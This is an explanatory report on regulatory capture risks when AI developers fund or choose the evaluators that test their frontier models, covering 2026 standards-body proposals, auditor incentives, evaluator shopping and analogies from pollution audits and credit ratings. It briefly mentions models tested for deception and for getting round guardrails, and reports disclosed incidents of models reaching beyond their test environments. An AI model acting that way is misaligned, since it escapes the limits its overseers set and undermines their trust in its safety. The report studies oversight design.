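# Regulatory capture in industry-funded AI safety evaluators: conflicts of interest, recusal rules and safeguards

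## What an industry-funded evaluator is and what counts as capture

Outside bodies, called evaluators, increasingly test the most capable AI models and check the safety practices of their developers. An evaluator that conducts formal audits is usually called an auditor. Evaluators need staff, computing power and access to the models, and much of all three comes from developers or people who work for them. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads an oversight body to make decisions that serve the industry at the public's expense. Finance, medicine and energy have faced this problem for decades. In AI, it became a question of institutional design in 2026, when leading developers proposed that industry fund a standing US oversight body.

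### The 2026 proposals

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called on the United States to set up a Frontier AI Standards Body (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). He modeled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

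The body would choose benchmarks, and any model above certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". Its maker would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails. Once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", new models would have to pass it before release in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the protocol had met that standard. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

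Hassabis writes that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body must hire first-rate technical staff and pay for testing at scale. The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He went further than the essay in the interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, where he described a board with an independent majority.

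A month earlier, Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. The two plans share a funding source and both resemble FINRA, but Hassabis's plan starts with testing models, while Google's starts with auditing procedures. Under Google's plan, each developer would publish its own safety framework, hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it had followed that framework, and attest to the FARO before each major release that it had done so. Once the FARO had common standards, audits against them would follow.

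For a few weeks the government seemed to be moving toward adopting the idea, but the plan then stalled. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) notes that three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) relays an account in which the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

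OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and traced the work to Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now meant to launch a body on their own, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is expected to set standards for testing models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

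The heads of other AI developers have proposed alternatives to an industry-funded body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Hassabis's plan with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a federal agency able to block a release from its first day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Auditors and self-regulatory organisations

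Many evaluations fall short of what the word "audit" implies. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and afterwards asked people not to call the work an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* gives the reasons: METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no formal expectation that its findings would affect release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

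A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) oversees individual evaluators. Google's white paper defines SROs as private, industry-funded bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", subject to supervision and ultimately veto by a government agency (the supervisor). Some of Google's examples fit this definition better than others. FINRA fits, as does the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which answers to the federal energy regulator. The American Medical Association fits poorly because state boards license doctors.

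As its founders now plan it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not be an SRO by Google's own definition. It would have industry funding and perhaps rules, but no supervisor that could veto those rules. The SEC can overrule FINRA's board, but only the three developers founding the Authority, or the public, could make it back down. A supervisor may also be hard to find. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with a law that expressly lets it delegate powers to SROs and oversee them, though the electricity example suggests that Congress can create such an arrangement elsewhere.

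### Kinds of industry support

"Industry-funded" covers several arrangements that carry different risks, and the non-profit evaluators draw the line in different places.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. The rule on employees appears to have become stricter. In an undated forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, so long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes named those gifts and the free model access as examples of conflicting incentives. METR has since stopped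 allowing the gifts but still uses the free access, which is harder to give up because no donor can supply a developer's unreleased model.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants to make third-party auditing of frontier AI universal. The audits it runs are mostly pilots. Brundage, who co-founded AVERI after working at OpenAI, lists its funders in *The Launch of AVERI*. They include several foundations, an AI insurance company, and "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies", and no donor provides a majority of the funding. Brundage does not say which of these individuals hold shares in a developer, but some probably do, because stock is a standard part of pay at such companies. Five developers have also offered AVERI credits to use their models.

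In January, Apollo Research (2026) left its fiscal sponsor, an organisation that had housed it, and became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. If developers are among the buyers, as that demand suggests, Apollo has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it judges. When it announced the change, it also announced new governance mechanisms intended to hold it to its mission.

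| Kind of support | How it reaches the evaluator | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer selects its evaluator and pays it | Google's proposal that developers contract with auditors for yearly procedural audits |
| Levy | Every covered company must contribute, and none chooses the evaluator by paying | Proposed only: Hassabis's standards body, if it copies FINRA's member fees |
| Pooled fund | Several payers fill a common pot, and its managers decide who receives money | METR draws on pooled philanthropic funds; developers could pay into a similar one |
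| Donations from people with developer equity | Current or former staff give their own money | AVERI accepts gifts from non-executive staff and alumni, some of whom probably hold equity |
| Free compute or model access | The developer supplies credits, tokens or early access | METR's free tokens from developers |

Neither Hassabis nor Google says how a standards body would collect its money. "Industry funding" could mean a compulsory charge under a fixed formula or voluntary yearly payments from three companies. The difference matters because companies can withhold money after an unwelcome finding only if the payments are voluntary.

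### From conflict of interest to capture

Each row of the table describes a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. METR's free tokens are therefore a conflict even if every METR report is scrupulous. One can establish a conflict from a contract or a list of donors, without assessing the quality of the work.

Proving capture takes more than showing that industry funds an evaluator. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it through an identifiable mechanism. By this standard, a regulator is not captured if developers persuade it to do something that benefits the public, or if it makes a mistake without industry influence. Some influence is desirable, since developers know things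 about their models that nobody else does.

Suppose an industry-funded standards body drops a test for biological risk after developers complain about it. If every current model was already too capable for the test to distinguish between them, the developers gave good advice. But if the test still identified dangerous models and developers wanted it gone because it delayed their releases, the body has served them at the public's expense. The lobbying and funding look the same in both cases.

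Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set an even stricter standard in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should be able to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it, so a weakly captured evaluator may still be worth having.

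These standards are demanding, and in AI the first step is already contentious. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of policy experts, none of them then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models, and collected 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy had been captured by then, though many disliked how much influence industry had. It is somewhat easier to agree on what an evaluator should do than on what policy as a whole should do, because people who disagree about how much risk is tolerable can still agree that a tester should report what it found.

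Wei and colleagues class private regulators among the intermediaries through which industry reaches policymakers, so on their account a compromised evaluator counts as capture only if it then distorts policy. That fits a small non-profit whose reports a government may not read, but it fits a self-regulatory organization less well, because such an organization writes binding rules itself and a distorted rule is already a policy outcome.

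Capture theory began with George Stigler's argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. A few firms with a lot at stake organise more readily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Critics of the AI proposals make a similar argument. As Axios points out, the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process requires, and start-ups do not. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that rules would be too weak to constrain anyone. An industry-funded body could create both problems if its requirements burdened newcomers with paperwork but did not stop incumbents from releasing anything.

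Twenty years after Stigler, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled how capture works in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Their model has three parties: Congress, an agency and a firm. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, but it can always pretend that it hasn't. When costs are low and Congress doesn't know it, the firm keeps a surplus, R. The firm will therefore spend up to R on the agency's silence, probably through a future job or a favour rather than cash. Because favours are less efficient than cash, the model assumes that each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The agency can then gain at most R/(1 + λ) by hiding evidence, and Congress can keep it honest by making reporting low costs worth at least that much to it. Congress can also reduce R, so that the firm has less to lose from a report,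 or raise λ by making favours harder to deliver.

This model applies to AI fairly directly. The developer knows more than anyone about what its model can do, the evaluator may or may not find out, and R is the value of releasing on schedule with a clean report. Outsiders cannot distinguish an evaluator that looked hard and found nothing from one that found something and kept quiet. Banning the evaluator's staff from moving straight to a developer's payroll is one way to raise λ. Economists call the party in the middle, which can collude with those it watches, the supervisor. Under an SRO the problem occurs twice, since the SRO may hide what it learns about developers and the government supervisor above it may prefer not to look.

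The model leaves out influence that involves no bargain. Wei and colleagues describe cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions through common backgrounds, friendships or respect for its status. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool, so cultural capture seems at least as likely in AI as an exchange of favours, and it would be harder to detect.

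### The case for industry money

The usual argument for accepting developers' money despite these risks is that it helps attract talent. Google wants a FARO that can pay market-rate salaries, and Brundage makes the same case for a body that would oversee AI auditors, with "better-than-government salaries" alongside public accountability. Developers have an interest in making this argument, but evaluators that refuse their money report the same pressure. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. Testing also needs a lot of computing power, which public bodies may lack. Some members of the group planning the new standards authority doubt that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the resources to keep up, 李 reports.

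A levy under a fixed formula would also be steadier than other funding, because it would come in every year, whoever was in office. A legislature can cut an agency's budget in any year, and a foundation can change its priorities. Philanthropic funding can also be uneven. The *Support Us* page of Epoch AI, a research group, lists its larger donations, including $8.5 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Another argument for a levy, familiar from pollution control, is fairness. Developers create the risk and earn the revenue, so they and their customers should pay for the checking instead of taxpayers.

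Other funding sources also create conflicts of interest. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for income for the evaluators. Leicht would prefer strictly commercial evaluators that sell to governments and civil society. Public funding brings political control, and Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls.

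Nobody has measured how much better an AI evaluator becomes when industry pays for it. METR is some evidence that good work is possible without developers' money. Its *Why donate?* page records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside frontier companies might slip out of control. But testing every frontier model before release, with tests that change each quarter, is a much larger job than a pilot with willing companies, and donations may not cover it. The arguments from talent, steadiness and fairness are reasonable arguments for making developers pay, but not for letting a developer choose whom it pays, since a levy would satisfy all three.

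Payment is in any case only one way in. Developers can influence an evaluator through five channels, and the 2026 plans leave some room in each:

- **Selection.** Under Google's plan each developer would contract with its own auditor.
- **Agenda.** Hassabis would have the first tests developed in consultation with the developers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises the broader complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.
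- **Appointments.** Both plans put industry representatives on the board, and the companies planning the new standards authority are drawing up the list of people who might run it.
- **Confidentiality.** Google would send final audit reports to the FARO alone, after the company had had a chance to address the findings.
- **Enforcement.** Hassabis's tests would begin as voluntary. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, insists that standards be mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government authority.

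## What happens when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

Six of the largest AI companies are each due to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its own models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to set up an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. It must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls. An independent board committee then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

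The White House later announced, on 3 December, the end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so the auditors may start before those standards are in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

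Under the White House accord, each company will select its own auditor and presumably pay for the audit, since nobody else has offered to. This is a developer-pays model, and little requires the company or the auditor to keep the audit "independent". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

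The board committee is the closest thing to a safeguard. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company listed in the US to have a committee of independent directors hire and oversee its financial auditor, so that managers do not choose who checks their accounts. The accord's committees will receive the auditors' reports, but the published commitments do not require them to choose the auditors. Even if the committees did choose them, directors answer to shareholders, who may want the model released as much as the managers do.

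Some complaints about these gaps come from firms that hope to carry out the assessments. Desai (2026), who heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai imagines an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. To prevent this, Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

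Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. A-LIGN sells audits, and rules about who may conduct them would keep out some of its competitors. Stigler would have expected it to ask for such rules. But the remark about undercutting is also an auditor's admission that clients, left to themselves, may prefer a less thorough auditor.

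Legislators have been moving toward the same arrangement. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines three schemes that rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a government licenses to check developers against set safety outcomes. The schemes are the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July; California's SB 813, which failed this session; and a pilot that Connecticut enacted in the spring. Under all three, the developer would typically choose and pay its IVO. A pass from a lenient evaluator could be worth a lot of money, because SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits and certification in Connecticut will help a company in court.

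### When reporting a fault costs the evaluator money

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. The client may take its business elsewhere. Write V for the value of that client's future fees, and q for the added chance of losing the client by reporting. On average, then, reporting costs the evaluator qV. Concealment has a cost too, because the truth may come out. If p is the chance of that, and L is what the evaluator would lose in lawsuits and other business, concealment costs pL on average. Considering money alone, the evaluator gains by reporting only if

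pL > qV.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a client's future fees are worth $6 million to the evaluator, and that reporting raises the chance of losing them by 40 percentage points. Reporting then costs the evaluator $2.4 million on average. If exposure would cost it $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening, concealment costs $1 million on average, so the evaluator is $1.4 million better off keeping quiet. Reporting becomes the less costly choice only when the chance of exposure rises above 12%.

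Few evaluators would explicitly make this calculation, and many would report the fault at a loss because they care about the result. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to ask for another week of testing or how to word a summary. Brundage and colleagues warn of "conscious or unconscious bias" toward what the client wants. The inequality is still useful because most proposed safeguards change one of its four quantities. Inspecting auditors raises p, and legal liability raises L. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer brings q close to zero, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to favor reporting the fault.

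The numbers above understate a small evaluator's incentive to conceal, because an organisation cannot lose more than it has. If an evaluator is worth $5 million, L is at most $5 million, however much harm the model does, and concealment is profitable until the chance of exposure reaches 48%. Because a bankrupt auditor cannot compensate anyone, liability is a weaker threat to a start-up than to a large accounting firm.

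V, what the evaluator would lose by upsetting its client, can also include more than the evaluation fee. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen stood to lose both if it upset Enron, and its consulting meant it was auditing work it had helped to design. In the invented example, a consulting contract as large as the audit contract would double V to $12 million, and the evaluator would profit from concealment unless the chance of exposure was above 24%. An evaluator that charges nothing also has something to lose, because a developer can withhold access to its next model.

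Nobody knows how large p is for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations that run under confidential, separately negotiated contracts, so outsiders seldom know what an evaluator agreed to examine or what it found. Some faults do become public, however. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor who had just approved the relevant controls would have had to justify that approval. A failure of that kind seems more likely to be exposed than a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused.

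Developers' own staff face a harsher version of the same choice, because they could lose their jobs rather than one client. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify much of the aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An outside auditor with other clients should find it easier to speak up than these employees did, so even a developer-paid auditor may improve on the internal teams in the accord's second layer.

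### Shopping for a favourable result

An unsafe model can get a clean report without anyone concealing anything. Evaluators make honest mistakes, and a developer can benefit from them if it is free to hire another evaluator after a failed result. If each evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that three evaluators all catch the problem is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A developer that tries up to three evaluators until one passes the model therefore succeeds about 49% of the time. With up to five, it succeeds about 67% of the time.

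These figures assume that evaluators err independently, which is probably too pessimistic. Evaluators who run the same public benchmarks tend to miss the same faults. If their mistakes coincided exactly, the chance of a wrong pass would stay at 20% after a second and third attempt. The true figure would lie between 20% and 49%. A more varied set of evaluators is otherwise desirable, but it gives a developer shopping for a pass a better chance of finding one.

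Shopping for evaluators also makes an honest pass less informative. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and each evaluator independently passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the developer could try only one evaluator, a model that passed has about a 2.4% chance of being unsafe. If it could try up to three and needed only one pass, the chance is about 5.1%. A customer who sees only the final certificate cannot tell which happened, and so should trust every certificate a little less, including those of developers who hired one evaluator and accepted the result.

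A developer can ask several firms how they would run the test, without commissioning a full audit from each, and hire the one whose method seems least likely to cause it trouble. Firms know this and may relax their methods before anyone asks. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, finds "ample evidence" of this among credit rating agencies, which rate debt higher than its risk warrants to win business from clients who shop around. No comparable case in frontier AI has become public, though confidential contracts would make one hard to spot.

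A developer may have good reasons to change evaluators. The old one may have been slow or careless with secrets, or may have failed a safe model because of a bug in its own test. Getting a second opinion is sensible as long as readers see both. To ensure they do, each developer could disclose every evaluator it engaged for a given model, including those it dismissed. Companies listed in the US already have to tell the SEC when they change financial auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favorable evaluators. The AI industry is still some way from adopting either. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues observed that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors.

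### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the audited firm chooses its auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires plants with a high potential to pollute to commission regular environmental audits, and under the usual system each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and kept the rest under the usual one as a control group. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups was probably due to the change.

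The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Assignment.** Plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors drew a flat fee, fixed in advance, from a central pool.
- **Back-checks.** Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its reports matched the back-checks.

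The researchers also arranged back-checks at control plants to see how honest the ordinary system was. Auditors there systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust that damages lungs, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Overall, about 29% of audit readings in the control group falsely showed that a plant complied.

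Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, a modest reduction compared with the ordinary variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. This is consistent with the regulator reserving severe penalties for extreme violations, since those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

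This last finding matters for AI because an honest report does little if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's auditors reported to an agency that could fine a plant or close it. When a safety auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board, no such agency enforces the findings, so more truthful audits might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'.

The experiment cannot show that central payment works on its own, although advocates of central payment often cite it. Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. In terms of the inequality, the first two reduced q, because an auditor could no longer lose a client by upsetting it, while the back-checks raised p. Either change might account for most of the effect. Central payment alone could even have had disappointing results, since an auditor who gets a flat fee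 and is never checked can invent the readings without visiting the plant.

Fully separating the effects of the four elements would have required testing all sixteen combinations, with about 30 plants in each, which is too few to detect modest effects. The accuracy payments began in the second year, but comparing the two years gives only a hint of their effect, because by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

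Some AI evaluations are harder to check than chimney emissions. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few days later and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way if the developer preserves the exact version of the model and gives the second tester the same access. Judgements about whether a model would deceive its users are much harder to repeat, and two evaluators may disagree without either having lied. The 29% figure also does not predict how often AI evaluators would misreport, because they work in a different market with different professional norms. The direction of the effect does carry over. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made them much more truthful, even though the kind of auditor and the kind of measurement stayed the same.

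Regulators took notice of the findings on false reporting. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, attributes this to how convincing the findings were and to researchers who kept presenting the evidence to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Credit ratings and the argument from reputation

Credit ratings have a longer and more disputed history. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these judgements, but today the borrower, known as the issuer, usually does. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between those dates to test whether payment affected ratings. It compared the two agencies' ratings of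 the same bonds, so differences between bonds could not explain the result.

When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the issuer, because it expected higher fees or because the bond was of lower credit quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards that year for an unrelated reason, ratings would probably have risen more evenly.

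Higher ratings may still be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults. On that reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. A plausible reason is that issuers share more information with an agency they pay.

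Both accounts could be partly right. An agency could learn more from its clients and also rate them too favourably when a large fee was at stake. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, because a developer will show a contractor things it would never show a stranger. But bonds eventually default or get repaid, so Bonsall could check the ratings against what happened. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may never do so, and then nobody learns whether the evaluator who passed it was right.

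Defenders of issuer payment also argue that reputation keeps agencies honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes their reasoning that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking it. In the terms used above, L is so much larger than V that the agency does better by reporting even when exposure is unlikely. But the paper also notes that several studies have found that who pays affects the level of ratings. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* offers a theoretical model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, and attributes the distortion in ratings mainly to regulators' reliance on them and less to who pays. Lucas accepts that shopping inflates ratings but also doubts that removing issuer payment would be enough to make them accurate.

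Concern for its reputation can keep an evaluator strict only if the people who read its reports find out about its mistakes and can put pressure on the client who pays it. Bond investors see defaults, and they can demand a higher interest rate from an issuer whose rating they distrust, which gives the issuer a reason to hire an agency that investors believe. Similarly, a bank or hospital choosing between AI models might insist on an audit by a firm known to be strict, and developers would then compete to hire strict firms. But the customer would have to see the report, and under the White House accord, reports go to a board committee, with no promise that anyone else will read them.

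Legal privileges for certified developers would weaken this discipline further. If a certificate protects a company in court, the company will want one whether or not anybody believes it. Regulators created a similar demand for ratings when they tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds the banks owned. A bank then had a reason to welcome a generous rating even if it thought the bond was risky.

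Arthur Andersen's collapse is hard to explain if reputation alone is enough to keep auditors honest. It was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had a great deal to lose, yet it collapsed in the aftermath of Enron. Its partners may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. Another explanation is that the whole firm bore the loss, while the people who handled Enron benefited from the fees. Brundage and colleagues write that Andersen's internal incentives favoured client satisfaction. A firm's reputation restrains its staff only to the extent that their own pay and careers depend on it.

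### Limits on revenue from one client

Reputation protects an evaluator's honesty best when no single client matters much to it. To see why, suppose that exposure would destroy the evaluator's whole business, so that L is the value of all its future revenue. If one client supplies a share s of that revenue, then V = sL, and the condition pL > qV simplifies to

p > qs.

In the earlier example, with a $6 million client and a $20 million business, s is 30%. If q is still 0.4, reporting pays once the chance of exposure exceeds 12%. If the client supplied only 10% of revenue, that threshold would fall to 4%.

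Other fields limit this share directly. An SEC rule bars a credit rating agency from rating debt at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's ethical standard bars a firm from continuing to audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's fees. The international code of ethics for accountants is looser. When a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must disclose this and consider bringing in an outside reviewer, and after five years it must normally resign.

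Frontier AI has too few developers for such limits to work easily. If an evaluator had all six companies in the White House accord as clients and charged them equally, each would provide 16.7% of its revenue, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. If one developer paid more than the others because it released more models, the evaluator would need even more clients.

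The specialist evaluators are also small. Early in 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, with roughly 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research and between 21 and 50 at METR. A 20-person evaluator with a budget of $6 million would reach the 10% limit with a single $600,000 contract, and serious testing of a frontier model could easily cost that much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, but it makes allowance for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

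A global accounting firm would have no such trouble, because a $6 million contract would be a tiny share of its revenue. A strict limit would therefore shift work toward large generalists and away from the specialists who know most about how models misbehave. Brundage and colleagues note that conventional security auditing is mature, while methods for assessing AI-specific threats, such as attacks that make a model misbehave, are much less developed. Large firms may also have consulting contracts with the same developers. And a firm-wide percentage can hide how much the evaluation team depends on the developer, which may be its only client. Measuring the limit against the team's revenue would reveal this, though the firm could redraw its internal boundaries to avoid the limit.

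In 2008 the SEC temporarily exempted LACE Financial, a small rating agency, from its 10% limit on revenue from a single client. AI rules could also start with a higher limit and lower it as the market grows. In the meantime, an evaluator above the limit could publish each client's share of its revenue and submit to extra review, as under the accountants' code. A sensible limit would also count free computing power and model credits at their market price, and would treat closely linked developers as one client. For example, Google and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic, so an evaluator that displeases Anthropic may also displease two other potential clients.

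Limiting the share of income from each client does not reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers as a group. An evaluator with eleven developer clients of equal size would satisfy every rule described here and still get all of its income from the industry it judges. It could absorb the loss of one client over a harsh finding, but if all of them disliked the same expensive test, it would have no other buyers for that test.

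## Ways to pay evaluators that remove the developer's choice

An evaluator depends less on developers if someone else chooses and pays it, such as a common fund, a clearinghouse that assigns auditors, an insurer, a government or a charity. But whoever chooses may also have reasons to prefer a lenient evaluator, so the change helps only if they want accurate results more than the developer did.

### Levies and pooled funds

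*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes funding a self-regulatory standards body through a levy on companies that provide computing power. These companies would recover the levy by raising prices for all their customers, including those who run foreign or open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on American servers. Because many customers would share the cost, no single developer would supply much of the money. The body's own staff would test the models, so developers could not choose their evaluator.

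The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as percentages of spending on computing. The SRO would set its own budget between those bounds, subject to its supervisor's approval. If covered spending were $200 billion a year and the bounds were 0.05% and 0.2%, the SRO's income would be between $100 million and $400 million. Thomas takes $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay, so the minimum would cover the salaries of 100 engineers, with nothing left for tests. Developers who resented a strict SRO could still lobby for a cut from $400 million to $100 million, which would cripple most organisations. The bounds therefore protect the SRO much better if they are close together.

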